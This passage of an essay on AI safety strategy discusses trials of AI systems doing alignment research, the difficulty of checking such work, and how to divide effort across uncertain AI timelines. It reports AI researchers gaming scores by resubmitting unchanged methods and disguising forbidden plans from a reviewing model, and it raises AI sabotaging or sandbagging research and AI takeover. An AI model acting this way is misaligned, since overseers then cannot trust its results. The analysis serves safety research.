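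A smaller trial came closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit that covered only the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

Two of the findings bear on Nesov's argument. The 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the AI chose its own direction, which suggests that human guidance adds little. But all 60 runs drew on published human research, and when Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is only suggestive, because they compared just one run of each kind. The AI researchers also stayed close to what they had read, and 98% of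 their sycophancy methods built on the same published approach.

Earlier human work seems to steer AI researchers, as Nesov expected, though here the influence came from the published literature and not from an expert's starting idea. This also supports Charbel-Raphaël's worry, because an AI that follows the dominant literature will probably follow it even when it is wrong.

The work went quickly because each round was short. Five AI researchers shared about 150 methods, which comes to about 30 rounds each, and each round took at most about an hour and a half. If each round took a month, the same 30 rounds would take two and a half years. Chen and colleagues expect similar delays for harder faults, which may appear only when a model works on its own for days. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

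Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research that has no numerical score to improve. They gave it the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent, which ran on Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

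The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

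The agents went wrong mainly in deciding what to do next. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper claiming that no solution of that kind existed. Their own AI reviewers repeatedly judged the drafts inadequate. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. Both finished with more than half their budget unused.

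A second run of the data question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems. This agent found real data, whereas the first had mostly used artificial changes, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The study's core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon begin improving itself uncontrollably. Companies have since released stronger models. The failures still matter for long chains, because a researcher on a 25-year project must repeatedly notice that an approach has failed and go back. An agent that can't do this within six days is unlikely to manage it over years, however fast it works.

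In September, a month after that study, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. By then, agents in its research organisation were running for about 25 hours in total for every eight-hour day of human work.

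OpenAI's own measurements don't show research going three times as fast. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, in line with Amdahl's law. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

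The OpenAI report and the Kirgis study conflict less than they seem to. Both describe agents that carry out defined tasks well but are either weak at deciding which tasks are worth doing or rarely used to decide.

### Checking research that has no score

How well an AI's performance on short tasks predicts its performance on long chains depends on whether someone catches its mistakes. Suppose a chain has 100 steps and the AI gets each step right 90% of the time. If someone spots every failure immediately and the AI repeats the step, the chain takes about 11% longer than it would without failures. If nobody spots them, and one bad step ruins the result, the chance that the result is sound is about 1 in 38,000. Success on scorable tasks is evidence about the first situation, because scoring reveals the failures.

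In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a clear measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether a result fits the data, what it predicts, or whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, they have no experiments or proofs to rely on, so they have to think about whether an argument is good. His examples are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

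By this scheme, Chen and colleagues tested number-go-up research. Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to normal science, and the agents already did much worse. Neither study tested conceptual research, which is where agent foundations and most of the longest proposed chains belong. (A theorist can check a proof about agents step by step, but not whether its definitions capture what matters about real ones.)

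Carlsmith is nonetheless fairly hopeful. A lot of alignment research is empirical, and he thinks people could automate that part first. They could then use large amounts of automated empirical research to study how to check the rest, for example by testing which methods help people judge arguments they can't follow unaided, or how AI behaves when it moves from work people can check to work they can't. He also expects that an AI able to escape human control would be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. So there will probably be some period before a disaster when AI can do this research, although that period may be too short.

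Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about checking the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing research could badly mislead people without intending to. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. AI may also make kinds of mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. And copies of the same AI are likely to make the same mistakes, because they share the same training.

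Shared errors matter most when people combine evidence that a model is safe. If five tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that it passes all five is about 1 in 3,000. If all five tests share the same flaw, the chance is 1 in 5. An AI that produces hundreds of studies may therefore make a safety case look far stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues add that choosing which research directions to fund is also hard to check, so handing that choice to AI doesn't avoid the problem.

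Scientists usually correct such mistakes by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not be able to try again if they discover their mistake only after a company has deployed a misaligned system.

In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader wrote that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because capabilities researchers can ultimately measure success by revenue and can recover from a failure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives a related reason. Companies now train models on tasks with verifiable answers, which may make the models better at capabilities research than at alignment research. Carlsmith takes some comfort in expecting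 companies to spend money on solving evaluation problems, since capabilities researchers face them too, but he accepts that the solutions could come too late.

All this assumes that the AI is trying to help. Haiku, one of Nesov's readers, dismissed the whole plan, arguing that the AI people want to use is misaligned and untrustworthy. Carlsmith also takes seriously the danger that an AI with its own aims might sabotage research, or do it worse than it could. People would then need much stricter checks.

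Evidence on whether current AI researchers cheat is mixed. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases in which an AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In a few cases, the AI tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the data didn't support them. Neither study shows what a capable AI would do if it were trying hard not to be caught, and Chen and colleagues say their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

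AI labour will therefore probably shorten chains of experimental safety research considerably when results come back quickly and tests are hard to cheat. For conceptual chains, the gain depends on whether people can trust the AI's output, and this affects which unfinished work is most worth leaving behind. In the 25-year example, six years of human thinking saved the AI researchers about seven months. Work that halved checking time would save them almost two years and make them less likely to build later steps on a mistake.

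## How should effort be divided when nobody knows how long the window is?

After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought the critical moment was too close for him to write another. By March 2026 he had decided that he had overrated this argument. With a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving during the five years it would take to write, a new book would still keep about 80% of its value.

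The same calculation works for any project that has to be finished before it does much good:

expected value = value if finished in time × chance that the window outlasts the project

A 12-year project keeps half its value on Ord's forecast, because his median date is 12 years away. He gives no figure for 25 years, but he puts a 10% chance on the window lasting more than a century. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years) through those two points gives a 25-year chain about a one-in-three chance of finishing within the window. This is an interpolation, and Ord's own curve may differ by several percentage points.

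| Time the project needs | Chance that the window outlasts it | Source of the figure | How much better than immediate work it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90% | Ord | 1.1 times |
| 5 years | 80% | Ord | 1.25 times |
| 10 years | 57% | Interpolation | 1.8 times |
| 12 years | 50% | Ord | 2 times |
| 25 years | 33% | Interpolation | 3 times |
| 40 years | 23% | Interpolation | 4.3 times |

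The ten-year figure comes from a second curve, drawn through Ord's median and his 10% chance of a window under three years. That curve also matches his 20% chance of a window under five years.

### How good does a slow project have to be?

Ord lists several kinds of work that can be very valuable, but only after some years: founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, foundational research, a PhD, a major career change, rising through a large organisation or a government, and training students. To someone who counts only the next three years, other work will usually look better. But a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. He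 concludes that people working on transformative AI probably undervalue work that needs five years or more.

Ord's own example is Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as he would have by giving alone. With a multiple that large, even a one-in-three chance of finishing in time would not be much of a concern.

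But Ord's example is a success, and a founder has to decide before knowing whether she will succeed. Suppose a new organisation has a one in 50 chance of doing 100 times as much good as its founder could do directly, and otherwise achieves nothing. On average, it does twice as much good as her direct work would, but if it needs 12 years, the delay cancels that advantage under Ord's forecast. The calculation should use the average multiple across failures and successes, which nobody knows for most slow projects.

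The answer also depends on whose forecast one uses. In March, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current American presidential term, a 35% chance that it would arrive during the next, and a 13% chance for the one after that. On those figures, a project that finishes in January 2033 keeps 37% of its value and one that finishes in January 2037 keeps 24%, so the second must be about four times as good as immediate work. This rules out many slow projects, though not exceptional ones. Under his group's later forecasts, slow projects keep less of their value.

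### Why many people would put short windows first

Ord says AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable if it is done early. In some cases, he thinks this advantage matters more than the chance that slow work will finish too late.

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 argument for early work gives a way to estimate the bonus. In his first model, an extra hour of work on a problem is worth less the more work the problem will receive in total. When he wrote, his colleagues thought AI was much less likely to arrive within 20 years than in the 50 years after that. Ord's current forecast, interpolated as before, gives the first period a 62% chance and the second 24%. The 20-year dividing line has therefore become less useful, since most disagreement is now about the first 20 years. Cotton-Barratt chose it because he thought strategies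 naturally divided there, and he said that others could move it.

On Ord's forecast, there is a 20% chance that the window is under five years and a 42% chance that it is five to 20 years. Suppose the typical deadlines for these windows are year 3 and year 12, and the total work ever done on AI safety grows by 20% a year. That total will be about five times as large in year 12 as in year 3, so an extra hour does about five times as much good if the deadline is year 3. Because the shorter windows are about half as likely, direct work for them is about two and a half times as valuable as direct work for the longer ones. At 10% growth, the two are roughly equal in value.

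Cotton-Barratt's second model removes this bonus. If new work attracts further work in proportion to the existing total, someone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. The benefit is the same whenever the deadline comes, so only the odds and the amount of past work on each problem matter. With equal past work, longer windows would be worth about twice as much. Real work lies between the two models, since a paper on a current safety technique attracts some new researchers but doesn't bring in a fixed percentage forever.

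His most durable conclusion is probably that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other. So an unusually good opportunity to prepare for one window is often worth more than a typical opportunity to prepare for the other.

One reader of Ord's essay accepted the case for broad forecasts but thought most people should still concentrate on short windows. The reader argued that work is easier to target when the world has changed less, and that short windows are probably more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. The reader also expected work for short windows to remain useful in long ones, and thought work for long windows was less often useful in short ones.

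The record of technical research partly supports this. Learning from human preferences began with simulated robots and turned out to suit chatbots, but most of the specific remedies proposed in 2016 didn't transfer. Policies can also do harm over a longer period, as American chip restrictions may if they push China to build a better industry of its own. Ord adds that people who expect a short window may be too ready to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the leading companies and governments, when different people may be in charge by 2035.

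The best division also depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well unless it arrives very soon should work on the scenarios where it arrives early, since most of the risk is there. But a person who thinks disaster is likely by default may conclude, as Soares did, that it's better to work on scenarios where AI arrives later, because the futures that go well are mostly ones in which people had more time.

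### Why slow work can't simply wait its turn

One way to divide effort is to do the work suited to a short window now and leave the rest for later, in case the window turns out to be long. Postponing makes sense for work that many people can do at once. A hundred researchers can test models in 2035 as easily as in 2027, and probably with better tools.

Serial work, by contrast, has a latest starting date. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, a ten-year project can start as late as 2040, but a 25-year project had to start by 2025. By the time anyone is confident that the window is long, it will be too late to start the longest projects that would have fit in it.

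How much a delay reduces the value of research depends on how uncertain the deadline is. On Ord's forecast, starting a ten-year chain of research in 2031 instead of 2026 lowers its chance of finishing in time from 57% to 45%, so it loses about a fifth of its value. The same delay lowers the chance for a 25-year chain from 33% to 29%, a loss of about an eighth. The longer chain loses a smaller share because a window that lasts 25 years will probably last a good deal longer.

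This weakens the case for starting every slow project at once. Suppose a theorist expects to see the danger more clearly by 2031 and so choose a more valuable problem. Waiting until then to start the 25-year chain is worthwhile if she expects the problem to be at least 14% more valuable. For the ten-year chain, the threshold is about 27%. Ord's point about nearsightedness makes gains of that size believable. But if she believed the window would close around 2051, waiting five years would make the 25-year chain finish too late.

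A bigger problem with "short windows first" is that it can justify putting off long projects indefinitely. In 2031 there will still be some chance of transformative AI within five years, so the same argument will justify another delay. On Ord's forecast, someone who had started a 25-year chain in 2014, when he wrote his first essay on timing, would now have 13 years to go and a 48% chance of finishing, compared with 33% for someone who starts today.

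In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compared the problem to a town beside a volcano. Some experts say the volcano could erupt within a year, others that it will take ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

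Ord thinks governments make the more serious mistake by giving too little weight to AI arriving soon. He aims his complaint about neglecting long windows mainly at his own colleagues. So even with the same forecast, a government could need to shift effort toward short windows and a safety charity toward long ones.

### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Expected value also depends on leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a given time. Forethought compared leverage across its three scenarios, for 2027, 2035 and 2045, and left aside how likely each date is. It separates two ways of doing good:

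- reducing the risk that AI takes over, which is worth (reduction in risk) × (value of the future if AI doesn't take over);
- improving the future in other ways, which is worth (improvement) × (chance that AI doesn't take over).

The second factor in the first product matters because preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then controls everything. Two Forethought researchers estimated this factor, how good the future would be at each date given no AI takeover, by multiplying four probabilities. The table gives the first researcher's figure and then the second's.

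| If AI doesn't take over, the chance that | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| no other catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
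| Product, as published | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Each row after the first assumes that the earlier ones went well. The first researcher reached 76% for 2027 by giving the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it did, and China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it did. Together these make a risk of about 24%, and the remaining 76% is the chance of avoiding both outcomes. Later dates lower the American coup risk, because progress would probably be slower and institutions better prepared, but raise China's chance of leading.

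By these estimates, the future is worth 30 to 50% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, and 55 to 90% more than if it is 2045. The first researcher's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would reduce the 90% to about 75%. If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, a researcher who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 case only if she could lower the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points or so.

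Forethought thinks that well-informed people who can start direct work immediately may well meet this condition, because few others will have time to help. Donors probably won't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully within a year or two. With more time, they can fund new organisations and training, and may eventually pay for large amounts of AI labour. Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if the window lasts two to ten years. Direct work is best near the short end of that range, and money near the long end. It tentatively concludes that work to improve the future in other ways has the most leverage if the window is longer than ten years, because AI takeover is less likely then.

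Forethought stresses that these estimates are guesses. The two researchers' estimates of the chance that people with good enough values will have power differ by more than a factor of three, and they admit they could have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. An adjustment of 30 to 50% is also small compared with the disagreement about dates. The note is most useful for showing that donors and researchers can sensibly prefer different windows even when they agree about everything else.

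### Making the window longer

People can also try to gain time instead of fitting their work into the time they have. MIRI turned to this approach after years of work on agent foundations. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It had begun to shift its strategy in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. Its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it expected to prioritise policy and public communication over research.

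In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it hoped governments would hold back advanced AI "for a very long time". It continued to support some technical research. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was setting up teams for its new strategy and had enough money for about two years.

MIRI had decided that nobody would solve its old problem within the window, not that the problem was unimportant. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't even attempt alignment until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers. This plan makes the chain much longer, because someone must develop the enhancement before the enhanced people can start on alignment. One commenter thought such technology was many decades away. Another made the latest-starting-date argument that, if a halt might be short or fragile, people should begin building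 that field before the halt starts, so that researchers are ready to use it.

Many commenters welcomed the new strategy. One objected that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. That would be a serious loss if the window is long anyway, because few other organisations were doing this kind of theory.

Dario Amodei wants to gain much less time. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and by the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that "even an extra year or two", spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed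 three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

When Dario Amodei called for a slower AI race, he didn't ask anyone to stop training models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In November, Amodei (2026) followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which gives principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

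Eli Lifland thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (1 December 2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement because the United States isn't that far ahead of China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing its lead.

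### What an extra year or two would buy

Two more years help a project finish in time only if it would otherwise have missed the deadline by two years or less. The table shows how the extra time would affect chains of different lengths, assuming a slowdown adds two years to every possible window. The shorter forecast comes from the reader of Ord's essay who favoured short windows and gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Apart from Ord's own 90%, the figures are interpolations.

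| Length of chain | Ord's forecast | With two more years | Shorter forecast | With two more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90% | 99% | 69% | 94% |
| 10 years | 57% | 65% | 25% | 32% |
| 25 years | 33% | 35% | 6% | 7% |

A slowdown of that length would greatly help three-year projects if AI is close, and those are largely the projects Amodei has in mind. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and wants more time for interpretability, testing, and for companies to become more careful in their daily operations. Much of this work gives results within months or a few years.

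The same two extra years barely raise a 25-year chain's chance of finishing in time. It would need 15 extra years to have the chance that a ten-year chain has today. So Amodei, Lifland and MIRI disagree about how much time to ask for largely because they disagree about how much work remains. Amodei's year or two could be enough if existing methods mostly need refinement, but it would be far too short if safe AI requires a new theory of minds. In that case, researchers would need something closer to MIRI's "very long time."

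Unlike almost any research grant, extra time helps every unfinished chain at once. It also adds calendar years, which Soares thought much harder to replace than researcher-years. On Ord's forecast, raising the chance of a two-year slowdown by one percentage point raises each ten-year chain's chance of finishing by only about 0.08 points. Whether that beats working on a single chain depends on how likely campaigners are to succeed, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

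Early signs suggested that governments would not support the proposed slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Alberto expects that the slowdown won't happen.

Ord is more hopeful about the longer term. He told Wiblin that leaders will take the danger more seriously when existing systems make it visible, and that people give up too quickly on verifying that the other side is keeping an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other was destroying its bombers. Eventually someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Ord remarks that such ideas come after people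 have thought about a problem for a long time. Treaty work is therefore slow too, and a campaigner who waits until leaders are frightened may have no workable treaty to offer them.

Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes by default after a pause, whereas someone has to make the case for ending a moratorium. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the interview's written summary, also lists ways a moratorium could backfire. Companies might keep accumulating chips, and many might end up just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it lifts. The window would then close faster than it would have without a moratorium. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment could reduce this danger, and a moratorium that lasts for years might become normal and easier to keep.

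### Funders, senior researchers and students

Ord recommends that people specialise in different windows, so that someone is preparing for each plausible one. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the risk that AI arrives before a five-year project is finished might reduce the project's expected value by a fifth or even half. The project could still easily be the right choice for someone who would achieve ten times as much by doing it.

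Funders are in the best position to divide work among windows of different lengths, because they can pay for many projects at once. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule suggests giving each window a share of the total work proportional to its probability multiplied by what is at stake in it. The rule assumes that the chance of success in each window rises with the logarithm of the work done for it. On Ord's forecast, and with equal stakes, 20% of the work would go to windows under five years, 30% to windows of five to 12 years, and 50% to longer ones.

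The total effort includes work people will do later. If the window turns out to be long, research suited to it will receive plenty of money in the 2030s, so today's money should lean towards work that would help if the window is short. The exception is research whose steps must be done in order, because more money in the 2030s can't make up for the years lost before then. A funder should therefore support a few of these projects now, and commit the money for long enough that the researchers don't have to keep switching to whatever looks urgent.

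Senior researchers and officials who already understand the problem should mostly do work that would help if the window is short. They can start this month, and money can't produce many more people like them by 2028. Forethought and Ord agree on this, although Ord makes an exception for people with a rare chance to found an institution or a field. A similar exception applies to a theorist who is one of the few people able to work on a long chain, since she would be easier to replace on a team that tests models.

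**Students** can contribute less to a project that must finish next year, and they benefit more from taking time to train. On Ord's forecast, a student who begins a five-year PhD now has an 80% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, and about a 45% chance of finishing with at least ten years left to use the degree. On the shorter forecast, her chance of finishing in time is 50%. A shorter course, or a doctorate whose early papers would be useful on their own, is then a better choice unless the full degree would more than double what she can achieve.

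She should also be wary of deciding based on how foolish she would feel afterwards. Ord notes that people dread spending years on work that AI suddenly makes obsolete, and that this can put them off projects that were worth the risk. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that a similar fear would keep people from preparing for early AI, because they would look silly if they spent 20 years on it and it didn't come.
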